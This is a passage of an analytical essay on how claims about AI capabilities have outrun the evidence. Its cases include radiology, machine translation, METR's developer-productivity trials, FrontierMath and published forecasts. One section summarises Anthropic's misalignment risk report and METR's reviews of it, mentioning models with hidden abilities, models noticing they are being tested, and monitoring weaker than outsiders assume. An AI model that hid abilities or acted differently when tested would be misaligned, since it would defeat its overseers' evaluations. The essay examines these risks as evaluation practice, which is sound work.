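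Gans distinguishes Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton was an expert on whether neural networks would learn to read images, but how many doctors a country should train also depends on what radiologists do all day, the law, and how many scans people will want. In 2016 Hinton had evidence only about image reading. Networks had been improving rapidly at recognizing objects in photographs, and researchers were getting good results on medical images.

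AI became good at some narrow radiology tasks early on. In 2017, a program called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. But most such programs answer one question about one type of image. About 60 percent of them were for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which accounted for only a minority of scans. Accuracy could drop by as much as 20 percentage points on images from another hospital. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that staff radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images and the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. Radiologists who work remotely for several hospitals probably spend far more of their time on images, so the average may hide a group more exposed to automation.

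American radiologists still have plenty of work. Their number rose from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022, though it hardly changed relative to the population, according to *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*, published by the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and their caseload grew by a quarter between 2018 and early 2025, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Some of the extra work comes from AI, which has made scans faster and cheaper to produce. ALPAC had overlooked the same effect in translation.

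Meanwhile, AI tools have spread in radiology. The field accounts for 1,094 of the 1,430 AI devices that American regulators cleared up to 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, and roughly half of American radiologists use AI in some way. Evidence that these tools help patients is scarcer. MIT researchers found registered trials for only 0.3 percent of the cleared radiology tools, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

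That caution has a precedent in an earlier generation of software for finding breast cancer. American regulators approved it in 1998, and by 2010 radiologists used it on about three quarters of mammograms. A study of 43 clinics found that the seven that adopted it did 20 percent more biopsies and found no more cancer. The public insurer Medicare stopped paying extra for its use in 2018.

The forecast may still come true for reading images. In September 2026 Chinese researchers published a general-purpose imaging model in *Science*, which Sina's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026) calls the world's first at expert level. Such a model would remove the one-question limit. Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, has said that they "could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, an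 opinion piece by an AI vendor, quotes and disputes this remark. American public insurance pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and many malpractice insurers refuse to cover a diagnosis that software makes alone. Radiologists' job security therefore depends partly on rules that governments and insurers can change.

In a 2025 email to the New York Times, Hinton wrote that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected a radiologist and AI to interpret most images together (Lohr 2025, *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*). This defends his forecast better than his advice about training radiologists. That advice depended on the whole job, so a forecast about image analysis alone gave him no grounds for it.

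### Did anyone take the advice?

Hospitals kept training radiologists. The number of places for new trainees in diagnostic radiology in the United States grew from 1,099 in 2018 to 1,230 in 2025, according to APDR, the American association of radiology training directors. Closing the programmes for the five years from 2018 to 2022 would have cut 5,656 training places, equal to about 15 percent of the country's radiologists in 2022.

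Students were more receptive, at least in surveys. Ridley's *Fear of AI may be scaring medical students from radiology* reports a 2020 survey of 463 American students in which "one in six" avoided radiology because of AI. That fraction applies only to students who would otherwise have ranked radiology first, whose share of the sample fell from 21.4 to 17.7 percent, a loss of about 17 people. In Britain, about half of the students in one survey said AI made them less likely to consider radiology. *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology* suggests that the cause may have been "prominent non-domain experts" predicting the profession's demise, but the researchers had not tested this. The physician writing in the New Republic knew a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions.

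Application records show a smaller effect. *How Competitive Is the Match for Radiology Residency?* found that American students' interest in radiology had already fallen every year from 2009 to 2013, so a low point around 2016 would not prove that Hinton deterred applicants. *Recent Trends in Diagnostic Radiology Application and Match Rates*, by Futela, Malhotra and colleagues, found that competition for places increased sharply between 2016 and 2018, just after Hinton spoke. By APDR's figures, programmes failed to fill 35 places in 2020, about 3 percent, but filled every place in 2023.

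The pool of applicants has since shrunk by 15.5 percent. Newer AI may have contributed, although applications to all American medical specialties have also fallen from their peak. Fear of AI probably put off some students, but nobody can tell how much of that fear came from Hinton and how much from the people who repeated him. The training places still filled.

Partly because of Hinton's warning, the leaders of radiology at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota set up a group in 2016 to assess the technology, according to Lohr. The department now has forty people working on AI, and one of their tools measures a kidney's volume in an instant, which saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes per examination. Over the same period, the clinic's radiology staff grew by 55 percent, to more than 400.

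Gans argues that because radiology is thriving despite being an obvious target, people should be more confident that AI will not displace workers elsewhere. Translators are a counterexample. They too do more than convert sentences, but no law requires a licensed translator to sign a subtitle, and agencies have already cut their rates and moved them to postediting. Using radiology to reassure every other profession generalizes from one job to all of them, much as Hinton generalized from one task to a whole job.

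### How the claims outran the evidence

The 1954 Georgetown-IBM demonstration was misleading in another way, because its designers had written the program to handle the specific sentences it translated. In each case the evidence was real, but the people who presented it or heard about it claimed more than it showed.

| Claim | What the evidence supported | What people added |
|---|---|---|
| Georgetown-IBM, 1954 | A program could translate sentences that its makers had chosen | Translation in important fields might be three to five years away |
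| Fifth Generation, 1981 | Programs with hand-written rules worked in narrow subjects | Faster inference would lead to conversation and translation |
| Hinton, 2016 | Networks were learning to spot particular findings in images | Countries should train no more radiologists |
| Microsoft, 2018 | Crowd workers scored single sentences about equally | Machines had matched professional translators of news |

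Some of these errors were easier to catch than others. A spectator in 1954 could have asked the operator to punch in a sentence from that week's *Pravda*. To test Microsoft's claim, outsiders needed its data and a few weeks of professional translators' time. Checking Hinton's advice required only a description of a radiologist's working day, and no technical knowledge of AI. Gans and his colleagues wrote one for their book *Prediction Machines* (2018), and listed five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term. The Japanese plan was the hardest to refute, because it concerned machines that nobody had built. An outsider could have said that the case was weak, but only carrying out the project could show that faster inference was not enough.

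### Money that overstatement brought in

The strongest argument in favour of overstatement is that alarm about Japan led governments to fund useful research. Strategic Computing supported DARPA's work on speech recognition, including the programme that Charles Wayne organized around common tests. It also funded research on self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, where a student, Dean Pomerleau, trained a small neural network in the late 1980s to steer a van by watching a human driver. Both lines of work led towards methods that companies use today. In Britain, money from the Alvey programme let Edinburgh hire again after ten years of scarce funding. An evaluation of Alvey credited it with good research and closer links between universities and companies, though not with making British industry more competitive.

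The sponsors had expected little of this. The Strategic Computing plan relied heavily on programs with hand-written rules, as Japan's did, and that part held up worst over time. Speech recognition did well because researchers were turning to statistics and DARPA measured the results every year. The programme was broad enough to include work that its forecasts had not singled out. Japan's project put most of its money into one idea and had less to fall back on, apart from about a hundred young engineers with experience of parallel machines.

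The funding was also less secure than it looked. When Jacob Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, he sharply cut its AI work because he thought the field had promised too much. The Georgetown researchers had also lost their funding, nine years after their demonstration.

Microsoft's claim led to better tests, though no one has traced much money to it. Läubli and Toral might have made the same criticisms without it, since researchers had known for years that translated text differs from original text. But the announcement gave them a specific result to retest and the organizers a reason to change the evaluation within a year.

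## What would make a capability assessment safer to act on?

Other researchers could correct Microsoft's claim of human parity within six months because Microsoft had published its definition and data. ALPAC's appendices also included enough for readers to redo its calculations, but its conclusions left out most of the conditions those calculations depended on. Some organizations that assess AI now publish such conditions with their results, and their recent work gives some idea of how much this helps.

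### How much effort went into the test

Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a system's best performance before they judge it. ALPAC put in very little, since it used output from four programs whose dictionaries nobody had prepared for the test article. With current systems, a tester's budget can change the result as much as the choice of system.

First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems in October 2026. Each system had 24 hours and no human help, and thirty experts graded the anonymized answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered seven correctly for $36. ProofCouncil, a program that uses the same model but far more computing on each problem, answered nine correctly for $1,888. Anyone who quotes either score as a measure of what AI can do should therefore give the budget too. A system built on the open model Kimi K3 spent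 about $2,000 and still made major errors in every submission.

Published successes usually lack this information. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list what the mathematician Terence Tao found missing from claims that AI had solved open problems: the failed attempts, the cost, the amount of human guidance, and how much of the answer was already in the literature. They chose 68 open problems from Paul Erdős's collection and gave five AI models $300 for each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3 percent), and the other models solved none. In the preceding months, AI had settled several well-known open problems, including the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, to which it found a counterexample. The low score is consistent with those successes because it reflects a $300 budget and a list fixed in advance. A laboratory that spends more or chooses its problems may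 do much better.

Developers also test their own systems differently from outsiders. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 99.9 percent on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-3. The test's makers measured about 63 percent, according to a secondhand source, a post on noze's company blog also titled *GPT-6 Astra*. A gap of that size would be hard to interpret without a description of both set-ups.

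### Programmers who would not work without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) states its scope in its title. METR, an American research group that evaluates AI systems, had sixteen programmers work on real tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly chose whether they could use AI tools for each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The programmers thought the tools had made them faster, so a survey would have produced the opposite result.

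METR expected people to overgeneralize the result. In a note on how it communicates its research, METR (2025) said the obvious concern was that readers would conclude AI tools were not useful in general. It had recently published evidence that AI systems could complete tasks that take people one to two hours and were improving quickly.

The result was soon out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that ten programmers from the first trial now took 18 percent less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4 percent less, though both confidence intervals included zero.

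METR did not offer these numbers as the new answer, because the experiment no longer worked as designed. More programmers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One programmer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put people off. Some programmers ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long a task had taken them.

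These problems mostly hid the people and tasks that gained most from AI, so the true gain was probably larger than the estimate. METR called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase and described six other approaches, including shorter, more intensive experiments and experiments with fixed tasks.

METR also released the data, which an independent writer, TFD (2026), used to check part of this reasoning. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimated a speedup of 6 percent over all tasks and 12 percent on tasks that programmers had predicted AI would shorten a lot. If the tasks programmers held back were of that kind, as METR suspected, leaving them out lowered the average speedup.

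### Results that expire

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest section of a collection of mathematics problems that experts wrote for Epoch AI, a research organization. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later scored 13 percent and GPT-5.4 Pro 38 percent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch AI declared the test saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish good systems from better ones.

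ALPAC took 31 months from its first meeting to publication. A committee that first met in July 2025 and took as long would publish in February 2028, about 17 months after the test stopped being useful.

The early and late scores are not quite comparable. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It published this warning a month before it had corrected scores. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the corrected version, which fixed 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed seven. Some early systems may therefore have lost points for correct answers, but the correction explains little of the rise. Even if every answer that counted in July 2025 was to a sound problem, the best system had solved only about 8 percent of the sound ones (5 ÷ 0.62).

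The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI by more than 100 experts, has short updates between its full editions. The first edition came out in January 2025, followed by the *First key update* (2025) in October and the *Second key update* (2025), on safeguards, in November. The second full edition came out in February 2026. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field was moving too fast for one report a year. Short updates can correct a verdict before policymakers have relied on it for long, but publishing more often leaves less time for checking.

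An assessor can also run out of tasks that are hard enough. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June, it used 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on the trend of earlier models and on information from Anthropic. METR disclosed this, so readers could tell that the tests alone no longer supported the conclusion.

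### Right answer, wrong reasons

An outside reviewer can check whether a conclusion follows from the reasons given for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concluded that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. The report divides the argument into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that Anthropic would probably catch or contain harmful behaviour. It also lists ways the argument could fail, for example if models notice they are in a test more often than Anthropic believes.

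In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

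The disagreement about reasons affects how long the conclusion will last. If the risk is low because safeguards work, it may stay low in more capable models, but if it is low because the models are limited, the next model could overturn the conclusion. A reader who saw only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this.

Reviewers can also get a report changed. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews together, with an appendix explaining the differences. Review can still miss errors, as the Academy's own reviewers did with ALPAC's arithmetic slips.

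METR based its October review solely on Anthropic's internal report, but had much more access for a second one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought that the models of mid-July might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Outsiders cannot check much of the basis for this judgment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. Where it could, METR described the missing evidence in a table.

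Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, agrees that outside evaluators are valuable but argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgments. The evidence has to be public so that others can dispute what it means. ALPAC did better than Anthropic here, since readers can still find the report's mistakes in its own appendices.

### Four questions with separate answers

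ALPAC had to judge how good machine translation was, what it cost, who wanted it, and when it would improve. It combined these judgments into a single verdict, so its error about demand affected its advice on research.

First Proof's graders judged separately whether each proof was correct, well written and properly credited to earlier work, and the organizers reported the cost as its own figure. GPT-6 Astra got seven of ten problems right, but graders found its citations adequate in only four. A mathematician who wants an answer and a journal editor who wants a publishable paper can each use the figure they need.

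Assessments also need to ask about speed and value separately. In a survey by METR (2026), the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI tools but said the value of the work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times. METR doubted even the lower figures, partly because its own staff, who knew that programmers had misjudged their speed in the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. The International AI Safety Report also separates evidence from policy. It makes no specific policy recommendations, so a government can accept its account of the evidence and still disagree about what to do.

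Where an assessor has to combine such figures, he can publish how much the result depends on each assumption. In July, METR (2026) estimated how much AI raises a researcher's output if it speeds up coding but not other work. It used the formula

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

Here U is the researcher's output relative to his output before AI, β is the share of his time he used to spend coding, g is how many times faster he now codes, and σ is how easily extra code can substitute for other research work. METR did not know σ for AI research, so it calculated the result for a range of values.

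Suppose a researcher used to spend half his time coding and now codes four times as fast. The table gives his total output for several values of σ.

| σ | What it means | Output compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Code and other work are needed in fixed proportions | 1.6 times |
| 0.5 | Extra code substitutes poorly for other work | 1.8 times |
| 1 | Between the two | 2.0 times |
| 2 | Extra code substitutes well for other work | 2.5 times |

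The same measurement of coding speed is compatible with a gain of 60 percent or 150 percent. A reader given only one estimate would not see both possibilities or know that studying σ might be more useful than timing more programmers. ALPAC published part of a sensitivity analysis of this kind, varying the number of readers in its savings formula but not the extra time they needed.

### Forecasts that their authors correct

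The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, began publishing regular revisions of its forecasts in 2026. In April, one forecaster moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid 2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed their dates only slightly, but they admitted that their old method had "huge weaknesses" and added two new methods (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

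The November revision was much larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a factor that high by November.

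They published that figure, proposed explanations for the miss, and said their analysis was too preliminary for strong conclusions. They also showed results from several methods, which put the arrival of an AI that outperforms the best human researchers between early 2027 and mid-2028. All the forecasters now expected it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Before METR's estimate, the forecaster who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

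Readers can therefore see how wrong the group was and decide how far to trust it next time, which ALPAC's undated forecast did not allow. But the new forecast could be wrong. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and the public cannot see most of the evidence for its estimate. Frequent revision helps only sponsors who can change course. A laboratory that has lost its staff can't simply rehire them when a forecast is revised three months later.

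### What good practice cannot fix

These practices can expose errors sooner, but there is little evidence on whether they lead sponsors to make better decisions. Sponsors usually want one answer rather than a probability because they face a yes-or-no decision, as the three agencies that set up ALPAC did when deciding whether to renew grants. An assessor can still help by naming the condition that would reverse the advice. For instance, ALPAC could have advised agencies to use raw output for documents with fewer than about 15 readers, and to order a trial if they disputed the reading times.

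The best-informed assessors often have an interest in the result. METR (2026) disclosed that it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, that Anthropic could review and edit its summary, and that much of the evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks, came from the company. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

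Epoch AI had a similar problem with FrontierMath. OpenAI paid for the benchmark, and Epoch AI needed the company's permission to disclose this. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* concedes that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known the details. OpenAI could also see 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, so Epoch AI reported scores for the two groups separately. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 percent of those it could not. Cheating would produce the opposite pattern, though the difference was not statistically significant.

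Having assessors disclose their ties and test systems on held-out problems is more practical than requiring assessors to have no ties. Lighthill had no ties to AI research, and his report suffered because he knew little about it.

Caution can also mislead readers. METR qualified its February update so heavily that readers drew opposite conclusions from it. Some people posted that it had found an 18 percent productivity boost, but Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, pointed out that METR had not written that. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, reported that the estimate for the original programmers was "essentially unchanged", although it had moved from 19 percent slower to 18 percent faster. Some readers will keep using an old number when an assessor declines to endorse a new one.

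An earlier result also has more time to spread than its update. The blogger who wrote Birchtree's *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower* remembered METR's 2025 result because it had been "all over the place", but found the update only months after METR published it. METR's remedy is to write the most accurate description it can at every length, from a single sentence to the full paper, so that people who read only the shortest version are not misled. ALPAC's main text did not meet that standard on postediting because it left out the slower translators' gains from using machine output, which one more clause would have covered.
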